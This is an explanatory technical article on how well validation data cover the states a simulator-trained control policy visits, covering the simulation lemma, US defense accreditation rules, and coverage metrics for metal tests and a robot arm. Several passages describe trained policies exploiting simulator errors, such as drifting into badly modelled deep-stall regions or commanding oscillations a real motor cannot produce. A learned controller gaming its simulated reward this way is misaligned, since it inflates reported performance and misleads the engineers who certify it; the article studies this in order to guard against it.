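# Measuring how well validation data covers the states a trained policy visits

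## Simulator error and the states a policy visits

A simulator is a computer model that predicts what a system will do next from its current condition and a command. Engineers use simulators to train control policies. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from the current state. The state is the list of numbers describing the system and its surroundings, which for an aircraft could be airspeed, attitude, angular rates and wind. The action is the command given at that moment, such as an elevator deflection. In reinforcement learning, a training program runs the policy in the simulator, adds up a numerical reward over the steps, and adjusts the policy to increase the total. Because simulated steps take little time and crashes do no damage, a policy can go through millions of steps before it controls the real machine.

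How well a policy trained in a simulator works on the real system depends partly on how accurate the simulator is. Engineers check this by comparing the simulator's predictions with validation data, which are real measurements that they did not use to build or fit the simulator. The simulator error is the difference between what the simulator predicts from a state and action and what really follows. Engineers usually report its average over the validation data, which describes only the states where someone took measurements. A trained policy may spend most of its time in other states, where the errors can be large even if the average is low.

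### Where the measurements come from

Airliner simulators are a clear example of models built on measurements that cover only part of the range of flight. *Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, a joint NASA and Boeing study by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, examined how flight-training simulators behave once the wing has stalled. A wing stalls, losing lift, when its angle of attack (the angle at which it meets the air) is too steep. The airliner in the study stalls at about 12 degrees. The simulators' data were poor beyond that point because certification rules required very little of a simulator outside normal flight, and neither wind-tunnel programmes nor flight tests normally collected measurements there. Flight tests of a large transport at extreme angles are not feasible because of the danger and the loads on the structure.

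With the elevator fully nose-up, the airliner settles at an angle of attack of about 25 degrees in steady flight, and in piloted simulations a rearward centre of gravity and aggressive control inputs took it past 40. The training simulator that Foster and colleagues examined had values for those angles, but it extrapolated the pitching moment between 20 and 30 degrees and held it constant above 30. Compared with wind-tunnel measurements on scale models, this overstated the aircraft's pitch stability between 20 and 30 degrees and understated it above 30. The US Federal Aviation Administration later proposed technical standards for evaluating simulators in full stalls and in recovery from upsets, in its draft rule *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2014).

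Danger is only one cause of gaps in validation data. The data usually come from test flights, human operators or an earlier controller, and each of these sources covers some states more than others. A test pilot flies the manoeuvres on the test card. A competent operator corrects small deviations early, so the recordings contain few large ones. A new policy tends to visit a different set of states, and nobody knows which until training has finished.

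Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how the source of a model's training data affects the controller computed from that model. A simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls stood in for the real machine. Their batch method took all its data from one fixed source: small random disturbances around the desired path, an expert controller, or the expert controller with noise added to its commands. A second method took half its data from the same source and half from running the latest learned controller. On a hovering task, with and without a delay in the controls, the batch method performed well with only one of the three sources in each case, while the mixed method performed well with all three. Ross and Bagnell used these data to fit models, but validation data held back from the same flights would have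 had the same gaps.

System identification, an older engineering tradition of building models from measurements, tries to avoid the problem through the design of its experiments. Experimenters plan their inputs to cover the whole range of states and actions, hoping to get a model good enough for any later task. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts this approach with gathering data while a controller is being learned. Ross and Bagnell note that the tradition's guarantees depend on the true system belonging to the class of models under consideration. Experimenters also cannot get full coverage for an airliner past the stall.

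### Two averages of the same error

Write s for a state, a for an action and e(s,a) for the size of the simulator error there. The validation distribution v(s,a) is the share of the validation data that falls at that state and action. The ordinary validation score is then the average of e under v:

average under v = sum over all s and a of v(s,a) × e(s,a)

The quantity that concerns the policy has different weights. Its visitation distribution d(s,a), also called the occupancy measure, is the share of time the policy spends in each state and action. The exact definition uses a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes each later step count a little less than the one before:

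d(s,a) = (1 − γ) × sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × Pr(state s and action a at step t)

The sum 1 + γ + γ² + … equals 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front normalises d, making the shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the weight. Some papers, including *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026), leave the factor out. Their formulas have one fewer power of 1/(1 − γ) in front but mean the same thing.

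Replacing v with d in the average gives the simulator's average error over the states the policy visits. The two averages differ by the sum of (d − v) × e, so they agree if d equals v, if the error is the same everywhere, or if the differences happen to cancel. The average under d is larger when the policy spends extra time in states where the simulator is bad. This can happen when only the distribution of inputs changes and the simulator and the world stay the same, which statisticians call covariate shift. Importance weights, the ratios of d to v, can sometimes correct for it. Where v is zero and d is not, the ratio is undefined and the engineers have no measurement of the error.

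In an invented example, engineers have trained a flight controller in a simulator and hold 200 validation points from test flights. They divide the states into four regions and scale the errors so that the average error in level flight is 1.

| Flight region | Validation points | Validation share v | Policy's visit share d | Average error e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level flight | 140 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1 |
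| Turns | 50 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Near stall | 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Post-stall | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | unknown |

The plain validation average is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 1.5, which correctly describes the 200 points. But the controller spends half its time in the last two regions, which contain ten measurements, all on the near side of the stall.

Nobody has flown this controller yet, so the engineers got the visit shares in the table by running it in the simulator and counting. The d column therefore depends on the simulator whose accuracy is in doubt, and the post-stall share of 0.10 depends on it most.

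### From one-step errors to a gap in total reward

The simulation lemma connects the average one-step error under d to how well the policy does. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) traces the lemma to work by Kearns and Singh on how a learning system should explore.

Two Markov decision processes represent the world and the simulator. In each, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. As in *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026), the two processes differ only in those probabilities. If the simulator's rewards were also wrong, the bound would need another term. Each step earns a reward between 0 and R_max. The value V of a policy is its expected total reward, discounted by a factor of γ per step, so V is at most R_max/(1 − γ).

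For each state and action, the world has one probability distribution over next states and the simulator has another. Let TV(s,a) be the total-variation distance between them: half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. The bound is

|V in the world − V in the simulator| ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (average of TV under d)

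The proof replaces simulated transitions with real ones, one at a time. It uses runs in which the first t transitions are real and the rest are simulated. At t = 0 the expected reward is the simulated value, and as t grows it approaches the real value. Moving from t to t + 1 changes a single transition, at a state the policy reached through real transitions. The value after that transition lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), so the expected reward changes by at most this range times the expected TV at that step, discounted by γ^(t+1). Summed over all t, the discounted TV terms equal γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV under d, and multiplying by R_max/(1 − γ) gives the bound.

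In this version, d holds the visits in the real world, as it does in Dann and colleagues' proof and in *MoMA* (2024), a paper on training policies from fixed data. The exchange can also start with simulated transitions and end with real ones, in which case d holds the visits in the simulator and the constant is the same. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives the bound in this form, with a constant twice as large as necessary.

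The two forms can give different bounds for the same simulator. Lobel and Parr describe a world with two states, each of which leads only to itself. The first gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives none. Suppose the simulator wrongly moves the system from the first state to the second with probability 0.01 per step, and γ = 0.99. Starting in the first state, the real value is 100 and the simulated value is about 50.3, a gap of 49.7. The real system never leaves the first state, where TV is 0.01, so the form that uses real visits bounds the gap at 99. The simulated system spends only about half its discounted time there, so the average TV drops to 0.005 and the second form gives 49.7, equal to the true gap. If the real system made this move and the simulator did not, the two bounds would be swapped, so neither form is tighter in general.

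The two forms pose different difficulties for somebody deciding whether to fly a new controller. The first uses real visits, which are unknown until the controller has flown. The second uses simulated visits, which are available at once, but TV compares the simulator with the world, so the engineers still need real measurements at the states visited in simulation, and some of those may be unreachable or too dangerous to test. The second form also does not show which states the real system will visit. In the two-state example, the simulator has the system spend half its time in a state that the real system never enters. The flight controller's figure of 0.10 past the stall could likewise be far too high or far too low, and a bound on total reward would not show which.

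The constant is also large. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it is 9,900, while the largest possible value is 100. An average TV of 0.001 therefore allows a gap of 9.9, and once the average TV is slightly over 0.01, the bound no longer rules out any gap. Lobel and Parr trace this to the usual proof, which counts newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. They use the worst TV over all states instead of the average and track how much probability the two processes still share, which gives a bound that cannot be tightened without further assumptions. For a worst TV of 0.05, their bound on the gap is 83, compared with 495 from the usual formula. The simulation lemma is therefore more useful for showing which errors matter than for certifying a particular controller.

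Total variation is also hard to measure. Ross and Bagnell point out that a real transition shows only one outcome, not the probabilities behind it, so they bound TV through losses that can be estimated from samples, such as the likelihood of the observed next states under the model. TV also ignores the size of an error, which matters for quantities like speed and angle. If the world and the simulator each give a single definite next state, TV is 1 whenever the two differ at all. Dann and colleagues therefore prove a second version of the bound with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its constant is γ/(1 − γ) times L, where L limits how steeply the policy's simulated value can change between neighbouring states. When outcomes are definite, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the predicted next state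 and the real one. The errors in the flight controller's table are of this kind, and the bound again averages them under d.

### How training finds the errors

Differences in behaviour alone would make d differ from v, but that difference would not tend to do harm. Training makes it tend to do harm, because training keeps whatever raises the simulated score. The score can rise because the policy controls the system better or because the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour, and the score alone cannot be used to tell which.

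Ross and Bagnell describe how a fitted model can be badly wrong where data are sparse, and in some of those places makes an action look much better than it is. Training then draws the policy there. In other places the model makes an action look worse than it is, and the policy stays away. This second kind of error is harder to notice, because it may make the policy miss a good option but doesn't cause an unexpected failure on the first flight. Lobel and Parr's analysis covers both kinds of error. It shows that the trained policy falls short of the best possible policy by at most the sum of the two policies' value gaps. Measurements at the states the trained policy visits are informative only about that policy's gap. Estimating the other gap would require measurements at the states the best policy visits, and that policy is unknown.

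When policies are selected by their simulated scores, the winner's score tends to be too high, even if the simulator's errors average zero. Suppose two policies are each worth 10 on the real system, and the simulator misjudges each by +2 or −2, independently and with equal chance. The higher-scoring policy scores 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth, so the winner's simulated score averages 11 while its real worth is still 10. With ten such policies, the winner scores 12 in all but one case in 1,024, and reinforcement learning compares many more than ten. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this the simulation optimisation bias and shows that it makes simulated performance systematically too high, even when the errors in the simulator's physical parameters are unbiased.

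Repeated visits to a badly predicted transition make the problem worse. Dann and colleagues imagine a model that predicts correctly 99% of the time but fails on one crucial transition. That transition may be only one point in a hundred in the validation data, but a policy that benefits from it can return to it repeatedly, which increases the transition's share of d.

The airliner simulator held elevator effectiveness constant above 20 degrees angle of attack, which significantly overstated the aircraft's pitch control there. A controller trained in it could learn to enter a deep stall and rely on an elevator response that the aircraft cannot produce. Foster and colleagues raise a similar concern about human pilots, who may learn the wrong response if they practise upsets in a poor simulator. They call this "negative training".

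Direct evidence from hardware is more limited than the theory. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) reports on a robotic fish whose simplified simulator was accurate for moderate swimming motions but left out much of the unsteady physics of water. When the policy controlled the motor directly in simulation, it commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The fish's designers recommend letting the policy set only a few gait parameters, so that the physics has to be right only for the motions those parameters can produce. They think policies will generally exploit whatever a simulator fails to penalise, but they say their experiments do not prove it, and they never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) comes closer to a measurement. It reports walking policies that moved far outside the recorded data in the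 learned simulator and then failed in a physics simulator.

The flight controller's 0.40 near the stall has two possible explanations. Slow flight close to the stall may be the best way to do the task, or the simulator may make such flight easier than it is in reality. Ten validation points with an average error of 6 are limited evidence for deciding between them.

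## What US defense rules require of live data used to validate a simulator

*DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) requires every simulator that supports US Department of Defense decisions to be accredited, meaning officially certified as acceptable for a specific purpose. Officials decide separately for each use whether the data are sufficient. Ten measurements near the stall, for example, could be enough for one use and far too few for another. Staff must document the intended use, the acceptance criteria and the sources of the data, but the instruction sets no measure of how much the data must cover.

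The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024), which took effect in December 2024, gives more detailed rules. It covers simulators whose results replace live data in official operational and live fire tests. Live data are measurements from the real system in tests or use. Operational tests examine how well a system works in realistic use, and live fire tests examine how well it survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. The manual does not cover a simulator used only to train a controller, though the general instruction can still apply to it. The manual would cover the flight controller's simulator if a programme wanted to use its output in place of test results from real flights.

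### The validation plan

Staff must write a validation plan that lists the outputs they will compare and the range of conditions they will test. They must also describe any conditions they will hold fixed that could strongly affect the results. The plan must state how far the live data will cover the operational envelope, the range of conditions in which the military intends to use the system. For the rest of the envelope, staff must describe what other evidence they will need, "when possible".

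For the flight controller, this statement would show 190 points in level flight and turns, ten near the stall and none past it. Whether that is acceptable depends on criteria the testing organisation sets in an accreditation plan at the start of the process. The Department of Defense's simulation manual gives no minimum share of the envelope that live data must cover.

The manual forbids engineers to validate a simulator with data they used to create, fit or train it. But the Department also tells them to feed live data back into the simulator in repeated rounds of predicting, testing and refining, which leaves less data for validation. Suppose they use the ten near-stall points to correct the simulator's average error of 6. Those points can no longer validate the corrected version, so the region has no validation data until somebody flies there again. They could fit the correction to five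 points and validate it with the other five, but five points is very little data for either task.

### Choosing the test points

The Department wants testers to match the conditions of live tests and simulator runs and to cover as much of the operational space as possible. It also wants them to do a statistical analysis before the test to determine how much data they need. For both purposes, the manual tells programmes to use experimental design, including space-filling designs, which spread a limited number of test points over the whole range of conditions.

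The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) describes several such designs. A maximin design makes the smallest distance between any two points as large as possible. It covers the edges and corners well, but many of its points can share the same value of a factor, which wastes runs if the other factors turn out not to matter. A Latin hypercube design avoids this by spreading the points across each factor's range. For ten points and two factors, it divides each range into ten intervals and places one point in each row and each column of the grid. Ten points along the diagonal would satisfy that rule but leave two corners empty, so the guidebook recommends adding a second criterion, such as keeping the points far apart.

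A fast flexible filling design can exclude combinations of conditions that are impossible or unsafe. A computer scatters a large number of random points over the permitted region, groups them into as many clusters as there will be tests, and usually puts a test point at the centre of each cluster. The flight controller's engineers could exclude the post-stall region and spread their tests evenly over the rest, but they would have to state in their plan that they have no data past the stall.

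The guidebook recommends space-filling designs mainly for simulators that always give the same output for the same inputs, because repeating a run adds nothing. Live tests have random variation and cost more, so testers usually choose older designs that vary a few factors over a few levels. The guidebook's example is an invented test of a laser system that diverts heat-seeking missiles from helicopters. The test varies five factors, and about 34 runs give it 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, for each factor and each pair of factors. The guidebook says that testing all combinations would take 162 runs, but the levels it lists give only 48 combinations.

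The 34 runs are enough because the example assumes effects twice as large as the standard deviation of the noise. The guidebook also describes a missile whose miss distance has a standard deviation of 10 metres, where testers care about an improvement of 5 metres. The ratio of effect to noise is then 0.5. For a comparison of two missile variants with 95% confidence and 80% power, a standard approximation gives

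shots per variant ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.5² ≈ 63

With a ratio of 2, the same formula gives about 4.

Calculating how much data the test needs as a whole does not ensure enough data in each part of the envelope. Suppose the flight controller's errors have the same standard deviation σ in every region. The standard error of the average is then about 0.08σ in level flight, with 140 points, and 0.32σ near the stall, with ten. The engineers therefore know the average error near the stall about a quarter as precisely as in level flight, although the policy spends twice as much time near the stall.

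As a rule of thumb, the guidebook recommends at least ten simulator runs per factor, and more if the output changes rapidly. The helicopter in Ross and Bagnell's experiments has 21 state variables and 4 controls, so the minimum would be 250 runs. Testing every combination of just two values for each of these 25 factors would take more than 33 million. The rule is meant for fitting a statistical approximation to the simulator's output, and the Department of Defense treats it as a starting point. Following it would not place a test point near every state that a controller could reach.

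### Regions without live data

The Department of Defense's simulation manual tells planners to collect live data so that the simulator has to extrapolate as little as possible. For conditions where live data cannot be collected, staff may study how the simulator behaves across the operational space, measure how sensitive its output is to each input, compare the simulator with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. They may also validate each part of the simulator and the connections between parts, in some cases with laboratory tests. Staff may use physical laws or other well-established knowledge to extrapolate from a region with live data to one without, as long as they understand the simulator's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

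Wind-tunnel measurements like those Foster and colleagues used could provide part of this evidence for an airliner past the stall, but they would not establish how the full-size aircraft, its control system and its pilot behave together.

The Department of Defense's modelling guidebook separates statistical uncertainty, which testers can estimate by repeating a test, from knowledge uncertainty, which they can reduce only with new information, such as data from new conditions. A hundred more measurements in level flight would give a more precise average for the simulator's error in level flight, but its post-stall error would stay unknown.

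Using these alternatives does not guarantee accreditation. According to the manual, a lack of live data "may prevent the accreditation" of a simulator for the operational space, but the manual gives no threshold. Officials may accredit a simulator only after staff have validated it for the intended region of the envelope, so the flight controller's simulator might be accredited only for level flight and turns.

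This kind of boundary is hard to apply to a policy that crosses it, because a short visit to an unvalidated region can invalidate a long stretch of ordinary-looking flight afterward. In simulation, the controller spends 10% of its time past the stall. Suppose the simulated aircraft stalls, recovers in three seconds and flies on, while the real aircraft would stay stalled. Deleting those three seconds from the record would not make the rest of the run valid, because the real aircraft would never have reached the later states.

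### Scoring how far the data reach

The modelling guidebook also recommends a score called the model validation level, which runs from 0 to 9. It combines how well the simulator agrees with reference data, how trustworthy those data are, and how much of the intended domain they cover. Agreement at one combination of inputs is

fidelity = exp(−½ × ((m − r)/s_r)²) × exp(−(s_m − s_r)²/(s_m × s_r))

Here m and r are the average outputs of the simulator and the reference, and s_m and s_r are their spreads. Each spread is the square root of the sum of the sample variance and δ²/12, where δ is the resolution, the smallest step by which the output can change. Fidelity is 1 if both the averages and the spreads match. With equal spreads, it falls to 0.61 if the averages are one spread apart and to 0.14 if they are two apart.

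Because the formula divides the error by the reference's spread, the same error scores better where measurements scatter more. An error of 6 scores 0.61 if the spread is 6 and practically zero if the spread is 1. The second factor can also penalise a simulator for having no randomness. Suppose the real measurements have a spread of 1, and a simulator with a resolution of 0.1 predicts their average exactly but always gives the same output. Its spread is only about 0.03, so its fidelity is close to zero. Engineers would have to include the uncertainty in the simulator's inputs to get a useful score.

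The guidebook rates trustworthiness from level 1, expert judgement, to level 9, data from real operations, with live tests of the system at level 8. In an early version of the method, *Elements of a Mathematical Framework for Model Validation Levels* (Provost, Weeks and colleagues, 2022) gave each level a weight. Level 9 has a weight of 1, and each step down multiplies the weight by 0.61, the same factor that applies when the averages differ by one spread. Perfect agreement with laboratory data from a small-scale system, at level 5, therefore scores only 0.14.

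The third component comes closest to the share of the domain that engineers have validated:

scope coverage = volume coverage × density coverage

In the 2022 version, engineers rescale every factor to run from 0 to 1. They then compute the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points, and divide its volume by the volume of the domain. For up to five factors, they take the d-th root of this ratio, where d is the number of factors, because the ratio shrinks as factors are added. For example, data that fill 80% of the range of each of five factors occupy 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, of the domain's volume, and the fifth root brings this back to 0.8. With more than five factors, the method averages the result over all sets of five factors.

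A hull can be large but mostly empty, so the method also measures density. It spreads assessment points evenly over the domain and finds the distance from each one to the nearest reference measurement. A point gets full credit if that distance is below a minimum, none if it is above a maximum, and partial credit in between. Density coverage is the average credit. Provost and colleagues added the two limits because, under a simpler formula, a single measurement anywhere gave a point in the middle of the domain at least half credit.

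Both measures count every part of the domain equally, regardless of how often a policy visits it. Suppose the flight controller's domain has one factor, angle of attack from 0 to 16 degrees, and the measurements run from 0 to 12. Volume coverage is 0.75, whether the controller never exceeds 6 degrees or spends half its time above 12. Engineers could adapt the density measure by taking the assessment points from the policy's simulated flights. The average would then describe how close the data come to the states the policy visits in simulation.

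The final score combines the three components across input conditions and cannot exceed the level of the most trustworthy reference. *Model validation levels* (Stafford, Provost and Jones, 2025) presents it as a quick, automatic way to communicate a model's validity for a given use. It is convenient for tracking one simulator as new data arrive, but engineers would still need the component scores to tell whether a low score came from poor agreement, weak references or missing coverage. The guidebook advises using the levels together with methods suited to the particular simulator.

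### Rules for learned systems

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational and live fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, tells testers to define criteria for an adequate test and gives two example metrics. One measures how similar the test dataset is to the training dataset. The other compares the feature interactions present in a dataset with the operational environment. A feature interaction is a combination such as a particular time of day with a particular kind of terrain. For example, a dataset could include many night images and many desert images but none of a desert at night.

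Both metrics compare collections of data, which is close to comparing a validation distribution with a visitation distribution. But the manual excludes reinforcement learning until test procedures for it mature, so it does not apply to the flight controller. The similarity metric would also need some adaptation. The training dataset is usually fixed in supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers, but in reinforcement learning each version of the policy produces its own training data, including states that the final version may no longer visit.

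Some of the manual's other requirements would be useful for a learned controller. Test plans must allow for conditions that could push a system outside its expected bounds, and testers must document unexpected outcomes and help detect changes in the incoming data early. The Department of Defense also requires simulators that supplement live data in these tests to follow the simulation manual. None of these rules requires testers to record a trained policy's states and compare them with the validation data.

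Two 2025 Department of Defense guidebooks explain why learned systems are hard to test. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can change their outputs, and they have too many parameters to examine one by one, so testers cannot easily generalise from the cases they tried. The guidebook leaves a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* warns that components with hidden workings perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios. It recommends extensive simulation together with continuous testing, adversarial testing and runtime assurance, which monitors a system while it operates.

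### A fixed envelope and a moving policy

The simulation manual's coverage questions concern an envelope that people define in advance. This is incomplete for a learned policy, because testers usually set a trial's starting conditions and the policy determines much of what follows. Suppose testers start 100 simulated flights from an even spread of speeds and altitudes, and the controller slows towards the stall in every one. The states during the flights would be bunched in one corner of the envelope, even though the starting conditions covered it well.

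The manual's requirement to match live and simulated conditions can partly solve this problem. If testers fly the same controller in both, the live data come from states that the real aircraft reaches under that controller, with more measurements in the regions it visits more often. Testers can also measure the share of the real aircraft's visits that fall in each region. But this works only for the version of the controller they flew, and only where flying it is safe.

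There are still good reasons to use planned designs. An evenly spread design does not depend on the simulator's predictions, so it includes test points in regions that the policy avoids only because the simulator wrongly predicts poor results there. It also lets testers separate the effects of factors that tend to change together in ordinary flights. The points remain useful after the policy is retrained because testers did not choose them for one version of it.

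The flight controller's engineers could divide their next test flights between the two approaches. With 40 new points, they might spread 20 evenly over the part of the near-stall region that is safe to fly and place the other 20 at safe states from the policy's simulated flights. Ross and Bagnell's results with mixed data support this kind of division for fitting a model. For validation, the engineers would have to report a separate average for each set, because the two averages estimate different quantities.

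## Measuring coverage by convex hull and distance: material tests and a robot arm

Researchers who model metals measured coverage by volume and distance well before the Department of Defense's guidebook recommended it. *Defining predictive maturity for validated numerical simulations* (Hemez, Atamturktur and Unal, 2009; journal version 2010) described an index that combines a model's accuracy with the coverage of its tests. Its measure of coverage, η, is the volume of the tests' convex hull divided by the volume of the domain, the same ratio that Provost and colleagues later used for volume coverage.

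The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For points on a line, it is the interval from the lowest to the highest, and for three points on a plane, it is the triangle with those points as corners.

### Ten tests on beryllium

In *Demonstrating the Improvement of Predictive Maturity of a Computational Model* (2010), the same three engineers applied the index to a model of how beryllium deforms under load. The domain had two variables: temperature, from 70 to 600 kelvin, and strain rate (how fast the metal deforms), from 0.0001 to 4,000 per second. The predictive maturity index is

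PMI = η × (5/K)^(1/2) × (1 − δ)^(1/4) × exp((1 − η²)² − δ²)

K is the number of adjustable coefficients in the model. It was seven here, and 5 is typical for models of this kind. The scaled discrepancy δ is the size of the model's systematic error relative to the size of its predictions. The exponents are a matter of choice. With all ten tests, the index stayed above 60% as long as no exponent differed by more than 48% from its chosen value.

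Hemez and colleagues added the tests in stages and recalculated the index each time.

| Tests included | Coverage η | Discrepancy δ | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5 | 9.68% | 0.63% | 21.80% |
| 1–6 | 34.16% | 9.72% | 60.83% |
| 1–7 | 55.55% | 11.82% | 72.36% |
| 1–7 and 10 | 55.55% | 11.23% | 72.58% |
| 1–7, 10 and 11 | 62.74% | 12.01% | 73.12% |
| 1–7, 10, 11 and 12 | 74.25% | 16.85% | 71.24% |

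The discrepancy was smallest when the tests covered less than a tenth of the domain. Tests 1 to 5 all had strain rates between 3,000 and 3,900 per second, and the model matched them almost perfectly. The later tests were much slower, and the model did not fit fast and slow deformation together as well. The engineers calibrated the model to these tests, so δ is the error that remained after fitting, and the error on new measurements could have been larger.

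The index levels off at a little over 70%. Hemez and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that a model can reach maturity given enough tests, but the formula produces part of the plateau. With δ set to zero, the part that depends on coverage, η × exp((1 − η²)²), rises only from 0.896 to 0.908 as coverage goes from 55.55% to 74.25%, and its slope is zero at about 71% coverage.

The published coverage figures also differ from plain hull areas. The first two tests span only a line, which has no area, yet their published coverage is 3.11%. For all ten tests, the published coverage is 74%, but calculating it directly from the listed temperatures and strain rates, with strain rate on a logarithmic scale, gives about 64%.

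### Adding distance to the hull

Test 10 left coverage at 55.55% because it fell inside the hull of the earlier tests, even though its combination of temperature and strain rate was new. Atamturktur, Egeberg and colleagues (2015), in *Defining coverage of an operational domain using a modified nearest-neighbor metric*, proposed a measure that avoids this problem. Egeberg's thesis *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for Calibration and Validation* (2014) sets out four requirements for it. Any test at a new setting should raise coverage, and clustered tests should score worse than the same number spread out. The measure should also distinguish conditions inside the hull from those outside it, and should not depend on expert opinion.

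The calculation starts with a regular grid of g points over the domain:

D = (1/g) × sum over grid points of (distance to the nearest test + distance to the hull)

coverage = 1/D − 1/D_max

The distance to the hull is zero for points inside it, so only points outside get this penalty. D_max is the value of D for the worst plan, a single test in a corner of the domain. In a square with sides of length 1, the average distance from a corner is 0.765. With one test, the hull is that test, so both distances are the same and D_max is 2 × 0.765 = 1.53. Coverage starts at zero and has no upper limit. Engineers can use it to compare test plans for one domain, but it has no natural pass mark.

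Egeberg applied the measure to a model of an aluminium alloy at temperatures from 200 to 550 °C. Egeberg simulated the tests, using the model itself with a fixed set of coefficients to generate the "measurements". Ten batches of tests followed a small initial set. Coverage by the new measure rose with every batch, while the hull ratio did not change between the second and third batches or between the fifth and ninth. This confirms that the measure responds to tests inside the hull. Egeberg did not examine whether prediction errors were smaller when coverage was higher.

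Like Provost and colleagues' measures, these two give every part of the domain equal weight. In a report on validation, Hills and Leslie instead gave more weight to the measurements that matter most for the model's intended application. The next example does something similar by replacing the grid points with a policy's states.

Suppose the flight controller's validation points lie at angles of attack of 2, 4, 6 and 12 degrees, and the policy visits 9 and 18 degrees. The table also includes 13 degrees for comparison.

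| Angle of attack | Inside the hull? | Distance to nearest data | Distance to hull | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9° | Yes | 3° | 0° | 3° |
| 13° | No | 1° | 1° | 2° |
| 18° | No | 6° | 6° | 12° |

The hull test classifies 9 degrees as covered, even though there are no measurements between 6 and 12. It classifies 13 degrees as uncovered, although the nearest measurement is only 1 degree away. The distance measure rates 13 as better covered than 9, even after the penalty. Both measures classify 18 as uncovered.

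Neither measure accounts for the aircraft's physics. Egeberg notes that the distinction between inside and outside assumes the physics doesn't change between the tests. If this aircraft stalls at about 12 degrees, like the airliner in Foster and colleagues' study, 13 degrees is past the stall, and the simulator error there could be far larger than at 9 degrees.

Averages over the policy's visits can also hide a rare but distant state. If the policy spends 95% of its time at 9 degrees and 5% at 18, its average distance to the nearest data is 3.15 degrees, hardly more than at 9 degrees alone. Reporting the share of visits that are more than some distance from the nearest data, such as 4 degrees, would be more informative. A single stray measurement can make a state look covered. DataEval, a software package for checking datasets, by default requires 20 observations before it counts a point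 as covered.

### Ball positions for a robot arm

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared both kinds of coverage with a real robot's success rate. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball from a board that also held two red balls, and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy to imitate 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 human demonstrations, and held back another 25. Images from a fixed camera gave the position of the green ball at the start of each demonstration.

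| Training demonstrations | Median distance from a held-out ball to the nearest training ball | Held-out balls outside the hull |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 19 mm | 9 of 25 |
| 50 | 12 mm | 5 of 25 |
| 200 | 5 mm | 5 of 25 |

When the number of demonstrations increased from 50 to 200, the median distance fell by more than half, but the number of balls outside the hull stayed at five. All five were at the edges of the camera's view, and most of the new demonstrations were in the middle.

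Cowling then ran the policies on the real arm with the ball in ten standard positions. One position, at the near edge of the view, was outside the hull even with 200 demonstrations, although a training ball was only 6 mm away. It was also the hardest, with success in 22% of runs across all policies and training sets. It was 60 mm from the nearest of the 12 balls in the smallest training set, while the easiest position, with 45% success, was 9 mm from one of those balls.

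Across the ten positions, success tended to be lower where this distance was greater, with a rank correlation of −0.63 (p = 0.053). When Cowling compared positions within each size of training set, the average correlation was only −0.26, and there was no sign of the relation with 200 demonstrations. At the hardest position, part of the ball was also out of view, which could by itself explain the low success there. Cowling calls the link "suggestive rather than established".

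The most common failure was that the arm never left its rest position, which had little to do with where the ball was. This happened in 96% of runs with one type of policy, which was trained on recordings that included the pause before the demonstrator moved. The held-out demonstrations could not contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved, and a map of starting positions could not reveal it either.

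This study measured how well training data cover a task, without using a simulator. Engineers could make the same calculation by replacing the training balls with validation points and the held-out balls with the policy's states. But Cowling's results don't show how quickly a simulator's error grows with distance from the validation data.

### Hulls in many dimensions

The beryllium tests and the ball positions each have only two coordinates. With dozens of variables, almost every new point falls outside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) attributes this to volume collecting near a region's boundary as dimensions increase. For example, the middle 90% of each variable's range contains 81% of the volume with two variables, but only 7% with the 25 state and control variables of Ross and Bagnell's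 helicopter.

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the convex hull of the data if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d data points, and outside if there are fewer. For d = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

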